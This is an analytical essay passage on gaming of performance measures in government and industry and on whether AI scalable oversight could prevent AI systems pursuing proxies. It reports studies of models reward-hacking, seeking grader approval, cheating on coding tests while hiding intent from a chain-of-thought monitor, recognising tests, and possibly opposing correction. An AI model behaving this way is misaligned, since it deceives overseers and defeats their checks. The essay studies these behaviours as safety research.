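A reform can reduce gaming even if some of it comes back. Suppose a reform removes 60% of the gaming and half of that returns in a new form. Gaming falls by 30%, and after three such reforms only about a third of the original amount remains. Progress 8 may have worked like this, since the gaming returned on a smaller scale. But if the new form is more harmful, the reform can make things worse, as Brown and colleagues thought might have happened in Medicare after 2004.

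John and colleagues accept that some proxies survive the pressure to game them. A proxy can keep some information while scores inflate, or be so closely tied to the causes of the goal that nobody can fake it easily. Allowing for these cases makes their account more plausible but also hard to test. A failed measure fits the treadmill account, and so does one that holds up, because people may not have found the loophole yet. To be useful to a regulator, the account would have to predict how quickly gaming returns and how much of it does.

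### Muller's case for fewer rewards and more judgement

The historian Jerry Muller (2018) proposes reducing gaming by attaching fewer rewards to numbers. He distinguishes between professionals who use data to improve their own work and outsiders who use it to reward or punish them. A police department can use crime reports to decide where to send its cars. But if it promotes officers for low crime figures, some will record serious crimes as minor ones or not record them at all. Surgeons can learn by comparing their results, but when those results become public, some refuse to operate on difficult cases.

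Muller criticises what he calls *metric fixation*, the belief that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience and that rewarding people for those numbers is the best way to motivate them. His objections go beyond gaming. In an essay on the LSE Impact Blog, he pointed out that the analysts who found Osama bin Laden had worked on the problem for years, and any measure of their success in that time would have been zero. He also warned that organisations respond to gaming with more and more rules, which slow everyone down.

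*The Tyranny of Metrics* discusses Medicare's attempt to reduce the number of patients who return to hospital within 30 days. As strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* recounts, Medicare published hospitals' readmission rates and later fined those with high ones. Hospitals then gamed the measure by billing many returning patients as outpatients, which accounted for about half of the recorded fall in readmissions, though the other half may have been real.

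The eight cases partly support Muller. Soviet bonuses, American school penalties and English waiting-time targets all led people to neglect or falsify something. But relying more on judgement has its own problems. At the bank with the balanced scorecard, supervisors had wide discretion, and branch managers complained of favouritism. Removing pressure can also reduce useful effort, as seems to have happened when Wales stopped publishing league tables.

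Muller would keep measurement, but says it "demands judgment" about what to measure and whether to attach rewards. As a compromise, Manheim suggests using a number to set a standard or provide a limited incentive instead of asking people to maximise it. This gives people less reason to push the number to extremes, though those just below the standard still have a reason to cheat.

### What the average study finds

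Defenders of targets reply that critics dwell on the worst cases. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) combined 2,188 estimated effects from 49 studies and found that performance management had a small average effect. The effect was substantially larger in high-quality studies once the analysis took account of good management practices. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (George and van der Wal) also found a small positive effect of performance-related pay in public administration that varied by outcome and by country or region.

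Not every recommended practice seems to help. *Can Performance Management Best Practices Help Reduce Crime?* (Pasha) used a survey of 308 American police agencies and found less crime among those with performance management. But reporting results to citizens and giving officers more discretion made no significant difference, and consulting officers about targets was associated with worse results. Agencies chose their own practices, so those that consulted their officers may have differed in other ways.

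*Performance Management and Public Service Improvement* (Andrews, 2014), a review for the Welsh government's commission on public services, also concluded that targets and published comparisons generally improve services. It found them particularly good at raising exam results and shortening hospital waits. Schools and hospitals have learned to game these figures, so some of the measured benefit may not be real. One of the studies it covers found that Welsh councils with more targets tended to perform worse, which is a reason not to try to measure everything.

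*Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* argues that strong incentives can work where targets accurately measure the main things that matter and gaming is a secondary problem. They are riskier where the target is only a proxy, as in policing. The paper, written for Britain's national assessment of university research (REF), summarises research by Gwyn Bevan, who with Christopher Hood had described the English system of "targets and terror". It is hard to tell in advance which targets are safer. The paper includes ambulance response times among them, although some English ambulance trusts seem to have altered theirs.

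The same difficulty arose during the pandemic, when the British government set a target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April 2020. *Using targets to improve public services*, from the Institute for Government, reports that officials met the target only by encouraging tests for low-priority cases and changing what counted as a test. The government was measuring its own performance, which made even a seemingly simple count unreliable. The institute still thinks well-planned targets can improve services, and recommends developing them with the people who must meet them.

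The average effect should therefore count against the view that targets usually do harm, but it doesn't show whether improving a measure reduces gaming. Gerrish's 2,188 estimates come to about 45 per study, so they amount to far fewer than 2,188 independent tests. A positive average can also hide serious harm. If nine hospitals each improve by 2 points and a tenth gets worse by 10, the average still improves by 0.8 points. When a study judges success by the rewarded number itself, successful gaming looks like improvement.

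Andrews found very little research on how to overcome the harmful side effects of performance management. The review does pass on Hood's advice, which includes auditing the data, comparing it with outside sources such as satisfaction surveys, and keeping a minimum standard in place once organisations routinely meet a target. Governments could test these remedies by introducing them in some places before others.

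### Famous failures and short studies

Stories such as the Hanoi rats spread because they are absurd, and people rarely write about a measure that works. Suppose that 20 of 100 reforms fail badly, and that writers describe half of the failures but only one in twenty of the other reforms. Readers will hear about ten failures and four successes, which suggests a failure rate of about 71% when the true rate is 20%. The eight cases here have a similar bias, because researchers tend to study a measure closely once they suspect gaming.

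Other biases make reforms look better than they are. Skilful manipulation leaves few traces. Officials also tend to reform a measure after an especially bad year, and the next year would often have been better anyway. Regulators who agree to a randomised trial may be unusually willing to act on what it finds. Gujarat's regulator helped run the audit trial, so a less committed agency might not get the same results.

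Short studies also make reforms look more effective, because people need time to find a way round a new rule. An evaluation of Europe's new CO2 test that covered only 2018 cars would have shown that it removed nearly three quarters of the gap between official and real emissions, but the gap then began to grow again. Soviet fraud took longer to return, surging about five years after a crackdown seemed to have stopped it.

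Gaming does not always grow with time, and Gerrish found mixed evidence on how the effects of performance management change as systems age. But two of the most encouraging results in the table cover only short periods. Gujarat's audit trial lasted two years, and MedPAC has only one year of data on Medicare's stricter list of diagnoses. Longer studies are hard to arrange because governments tend to extend a successful reform to everyone, as Gujarat did with the permit market in Surat.

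## Would scalable oversight fix an economy run by AI?

In the eight cases, people did the gaming, and they often took years to find a way round a new rule. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a future in which AI systems do most of that searching. He called this half of his scenario "You get what you measure".

Trial and error works well when someone can measure success quickly. An AI system working for a political campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that win a voter's support. It can't learn in the same way to help the voter judge whether the candidate would govern well, because the result is known only years later, if at all. Christiano expected machine learning to make quickly measured goals ever easier to reach, while progress on other goals lagged behind. Police forces, for example, would get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing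 crime.

He thought people might really get richer for a time, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The systems would also be optimising the appearance of prosperity, so the usual statistics would give little warning. He did not think this was the most likely future, and said in the comments on his post that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

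### How debate works

Scalable oversight aims to improve the judgements that people use to train AI systems. One of the best-known methods is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018:

1. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, asks a question that is too hard to answer reliably alone.
2. Two copies of a stronger model defend different answers.
3. They take turns to attack each other's arguments, which narrows the dispute to smaller and smaller points.
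4. The judge rules on a point small enough to check.
5. Training rewards the copy that won, so both copies get better at winning debates.

Suppose one copy reports the total of a company's 1,024 payments and the other disputes it. The first copy must then give a separate total for each half of the list. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, so an honest opponent can always challenge a false one. After ten rounds a single payment remains in dispute, and the judge checks one invoice instead of 1,024.

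The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. But many arguments are harder to break into parts than a list of payments, and a dishonest debater may be able to build a long one whose error neither the opponent nor the judge can find. Debate also rewards winning the judge's approval, which is still a proxy for being right.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that oversight of this kind would prevent Christiano's scenario rests on five premises:

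1. The harm comes from AI systems pursuing proxies.
2. The fault lies in the objectives that people give those systems. AI researchers call this *outer misalignment*.
3. Oversight can supply better objectives.
4. The companies and governments that run the systems would use it.
5. New gaps between proxy and goal would not open faster than oversight closes them.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Oversight could still do a lot of good if some of them were only partly true.

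### Are badly chosen objectives the problem?

Pursuing proxies did serious harm in several of the cases, most clearly to the English eye patients who lost their sight. But a flawed proxy can also leave people better off, as the four-hour target probably did. So an economy full of AI systems pursuing proxies would not necessarily be worse than today's.

AI systems already game the measures used to judge them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely train on test questions, play down problems in their work and write programs that pass only the tests they face.

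The cases give mixed support to the idea that the objective is at fault. A Soviet factory that made heavy chandeliers and an English school that focused on pupils near a grade C were doing what their targets rewarded, so a better target could have helped. The tank factory in Cheliabinsk had a reasonable target, to finish a certain number of tanks, but lied about meeting it.

AI training can go wrong even with a good objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give three reasons why a trained model will almost never fully satisfy the objective its developers specified. No model can represent every possible solution, the training data cover only part of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. For example, an image model trained on ordinary photographs may learn to associate insects with leaves and then fail to recognise an insect on a bare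 floor. Researchers call the gap between the specified objective and what the model learns *inner misalignment*.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose systems. But their breakdown of the errors shows only that the total is above zero, and a model with small errors can be very useful. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that strong optimisation will make the errors much worse.

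### Do models learn to please the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades an AI system's answers, and training makes highly graded behaviour more common. The system may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that, which is called *reward-seeking*.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points. It was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may decline to cheat on a programming test only because it expects to be caught.

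The two motives are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models believed about their grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader preferred a compact way of writing loops in the Python programming language, while its users or developers preferred the longer way. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

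$$\text{grader gap} = \text{compact rate}_{\text{grader prefers compact}} - \text{compact rate}_{\text{grader prefers long}}.$$

If the first copy wrote compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The gap would be zero if neither preference affected the model's output, and negative if the output followed its users' preference.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the invented documents described conflicts between users and developers and left the grader out, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

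Honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The late version's choice to keep or break that promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work, much more than the early version's did.

The researchers also checked that their measure could detect models known to be gaming. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward-hack. The trained model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had not learned to hack as thoroughly, and its gap changed far less.

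The rising trend comes from a single training run, and other models may not show it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

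If a model is reward-seeking, a better objective will improve its behaviour only where it predicts that someone will grade it. American job-training centres did something similar when they helped trainees for exactly 13 weeks.

### Do oversight methods help weaker judges?

Of the eight cases, Gujarat's factory audits are the best evidence that oversight can improve both a measure and the behaviour it covers. The reform worked partly because the staff who repeated the tests could take their own samples of smoke and wastewater. A person judging an AI system's legal argument or scientific plan often has no comparable independent measurement, so debate has to provide a substitute.

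In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate by asking judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

These judges lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the right passage. A judge who has the information but can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help. In a larger set of experiments that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped AI judges that lacked the relevant text. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was weaker than they were.

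In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged claims about COVID-19 on which they already had strong opinions. Judges who watched two AI systems debate were about 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single AI adviser. The improvement was about 15% among people with mainstream views and 5% among sceptics. The debaters were probably not too skilled for people to follow, so the result is weak evidence about systems far more capable than their judges.

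Joshua Engels and colleagues studied that problem in 2025 by having models of different abilities play four games in which a weaker overseer tried to control or catch a stronger opponent. They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do if each supervised a slightly stronger one. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91% of the points. They estimated that with a 400-point gap between the weakest overseer and the strongest system, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game.

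The estimates vary so much by task that there may be no single answer to whether oversight works. Games also give each side equal reason to win, and real overseers can repeat checks or refuse to use a system they don't trust. Still, a success rate of about one in ten would be a poor basis for handing over an important decision.

### Would companies and governments use it?

In several of the cases, people knew how to improve a measure but others had a reason to block the change. European carmakers lobbied against a more accurate figure for plug-in hybrids, and regional Soviet officials protected factories that filed false reports. Critics who call the problem structural expect the same resistance with AI, because companies and governments gain from using the cheaper proxy.

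*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) develops this view in a model of a whole economy, where the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling but the cost of verifying the work stays tied to scarce human time. As a result, there is more and more work that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

Suppose that checking a piece of AI work costs a company $30. Without the check, one piece in ten causes $500 of damage, of which the company bears $100 and its customers or neighbours bear the rest. Skipping the check saves the company $30 and loses it $10 on average, so it comes out $20 ahead. But the total damage averages $50 per unchecked piece, which is more than the check costs, so the company ought to check.

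One remedy is to make the company pay for all the damage it causes. Catalini and colleagues favour such liability rules, along with public spending on verification. Scalable oversight is another remedy. If AI assistance cut the cost of checking from $30 to $8, it would be in the company's own interest to check. The structural argument therefore weakens if oversight research succeeds in making verification cheaper.

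Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can solve this by checking AI, because models may share blind spots. Three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims would let one in eight through. If all three miss the same claims, half get through, and people at the company may feel safer than they did with one check. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior jobs removes the training people need to become expert checkers.

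In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues more broadly that competition favours whoever pursues proxies most efficiently and that modern technology intensifies this selection. Both works are theoretical. They explain why unsupervised AI could spread through an economy, but they do not measure how far it has spread.

Better oversight can fail even if everyone adopts it, because an AI system can faithfully serve an organisation that is itself pursuing a proxy. If the managers of a private Medicare insurer want profit, an AI system that does exactly what they want will look for members whose care costs less than their risk scores predict. The insurer would see nothing wrong with the system's objective, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

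The cases are also partly reassuring, because governments sometimes imposed better measures on unwilling industries, as with the road test for nitrogen oxides and Medicare's stricter list of diagnoses. A rule that covers every company removes the fear of losing business to a less careful rival. Companies also have their own reasons to supervise AI that harms them directly. For example, if a software firm's coding agent fakes its tests, customers will soon complain.

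### How fast would new gaps open?

The proxy treadmill would be much harder to keep up with if AI systems found loopholes at machine speed and officials repaired them at the old pace. Suppose that a loophole takes four years to find and one year to repair. The measure then works for four years in every five, or 80% of the time. If AI makes the search 50 times faster and the repair still takes a year, the measure works about 7% of the time, since

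$$\frac{4/50}{4/50 + 1} = 0.07.$$

If AI makes the repair 50 times faster as well, the figure returns to 80%. Oversight therefore needs to speed up the whole process of correction, including the decision to act. The EU took years to agree on its plug-in hybrid corrections even with data from a million cars.

Training may also change which kind of gaming a model learns. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduced a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. An earlier, simpler model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

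A small calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either through a habit specific to that task or through reward-seeking, which works on all of them. At the start, the model is 1,000 times more likely to use the habit than to seek reward. Each training step makes whichever one succeeded 1% stronger.

- With 1,000 steps on one task, both approaches grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 1,000 times likelier.
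- With 100 steps on each of ten tasks, each habit grows 2.7 times stronger. Reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000 steps and grows about 21,000 times stronger, which makes it nearly eight times likelier than the habit.

A genuine wish to do what users want would also work on many tasks, so varied training could favour it too. Which of the two develops would depend partly on how often the grader rewards something users would not want. Better oversight makes such mistakes rarer, so it could help even though it doesn't remove the underlying pressure.

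The calculation also leaves out how rarely a model tries an unusual strategy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to account for this. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of a model's answers and those answers score $\bar{A}$ above average, each batch of training strengthens it by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. If the behaviour scores $g$ higher than the alternatives, then $\bar{A} = g(1-\pi)$, because the behaviour itself raises the average. The push is therefore proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. It is about 25 times stronger for a behaviour in half of all answers than for one in 1% of them.

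Beam's developers compared predicted with actual changes across 318 training runs. A behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its spread better than starting frequency alone. An overseer could use such forecasts to correct the grader before a bad behaviour spreads. Soviet planners and Medicare officials had no comparable forecasts, and usually learned of a loophole after people were using it. But the method can forecast only behaviour that someone has thought to look for.

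### The dispute over precedent

The 2019 essay *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether people would let machines pursue the wrong goal for long. Its main example is George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented a fast method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He used it to plan his diet, and promised his wife he would eat whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate sensibly.

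The essay argues that people normally try a new method on everything, notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. Computers made it far easier to optimise what people could express in numbers, but people kept valuing love and justice.

One reader replied that in Christiano's scenario AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, and that this has no real historical precedent. Another pointed out that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could safely ignore, whereas a system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone reviews its decisions.

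The eight cases suggest another weakness in the example. Dantzig chose the measure, ran the program and would have had to drink the vinegar himself. In most of the cases, a bad proxy benefited some people and harmed others. Soviet managers, for example, earned bonuses for potatoes that other people never received. Dantzig's error was also absurd enough to notice at once, whereas the gap between cars' official and real emissions grew for years and took millions of fuel records to measure properly.

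Still, the cases support the essay's basic claim that people notice gaming. Officials, journalists or researchers eventually discovered it in all eight, but they were much less reliable at stopping it.

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives precedents for people noticing a problem too late. In one, before 1840 and for some decades afterwards, individual Māori chiefs in New Zealand gained by trading land to the British for guns and tools, since a tribe without guns risked defeat by its neighbours. Together, these trades helped settlers take control of the country. Clarke suggests that competition, lobbying, disagreement about whether anything is wrong, and dependence on AI could similarly delay a correction, and that the AI systems themselves might eventually oppose it.

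The New Zealand example is a weak guide to systems that only pursue a bad proxy, because it involves an opponent with its own aims. Christiano has since said he thinks the problem would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power. If so, a future in which people can still correct AI might look like the eight cases, with long periods of waste and harm but no final loss of control. Carl Shulman went further in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that a lasting middle state was unlikely because people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to undo harms such as manipulation by social media.

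### Advantages of overseeing a machine

An overseer can test an AI system in ways that no inspector could test a hospital. Chicago retested 117 classrooms to catch cheating teachers, but a developer can run the same model through thousands of tests, changing one detail at a time and starting again with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier tests. Højmark and colleagues' experiment depended on this, since nobody can give two identical managers opposite beliefs about their bonus.

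Developers can also hold practice audits. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its graders and hide this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open copy of the model for other researchers, and reported that methods from the exercise had informed audits of real products. The teams knew there was a hidden fault to look for, which makes one easier to find.

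Retraining can change a model's behaviour quickly. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a method in which models learn rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The method reduced covert actions by the o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

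Results can also differ between models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved even on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, but two others improved much less.

Perhaps the most useful difference is that an overseer can often read a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

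Baker and colleagues then penalised the stronger model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Some cheating stopped at first, but with enough training the model went on cheating without writing down its intention, and the monitor missed it. The developers had turned an independent check into a target, which caused displacement within a single training run. Keeping the monitor out of training avoids this problem but gives up an easy way to correct the model.

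Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, so its written reasoning is an incomplete record. Monitors that read a model's internal activity may help. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which such a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

Clarke thought tampering would be harder to catch in AI systems than in human institutions, which people can at least partly understand. New York's police, for example, were eventually caught under-recording crimes to improve their figures. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that researchers can inspect a neural network far more closely than a human brain. Another commenter objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page more easily than anyone can explain a choice by Facebook's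 algorithm. Shah's argument has probably become stronger since 2020, because models now produce readable reasoning and researchers have better tools for examining their internal activity. But the overseer using those tools may itself be a model trained to score well with a grader.

### From one model to a whole economy

The debate experiments, the o3 results and the Beam forecasts all concern single models or small groups of them. They are evidence about whether a developer can train one system to do what its overseers want. None measured what happens when thousands of companies use such systems to compete with one another. Catalini and colleagues' model covers an economy, but nobody has yet tested its main predictions against data from a real one.

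Many companies build their products on the same few models, so some results about single models could matter more widely. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as van der Weij and colleagues predict, the same tendency could appear in banks, hospitals and ministries at once. Soviet managers, by contrast, had to learn to game their targets separately or from one another. The same fault could also mislead the systems checking the work if they were built on the same model.

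Sharing a model also makes repairs faster. When England removed the computing certificate from its league tables, each school had to replace the course. A developer that finds a fault in a widely used model can correct every copy within days if its customers accept the change.
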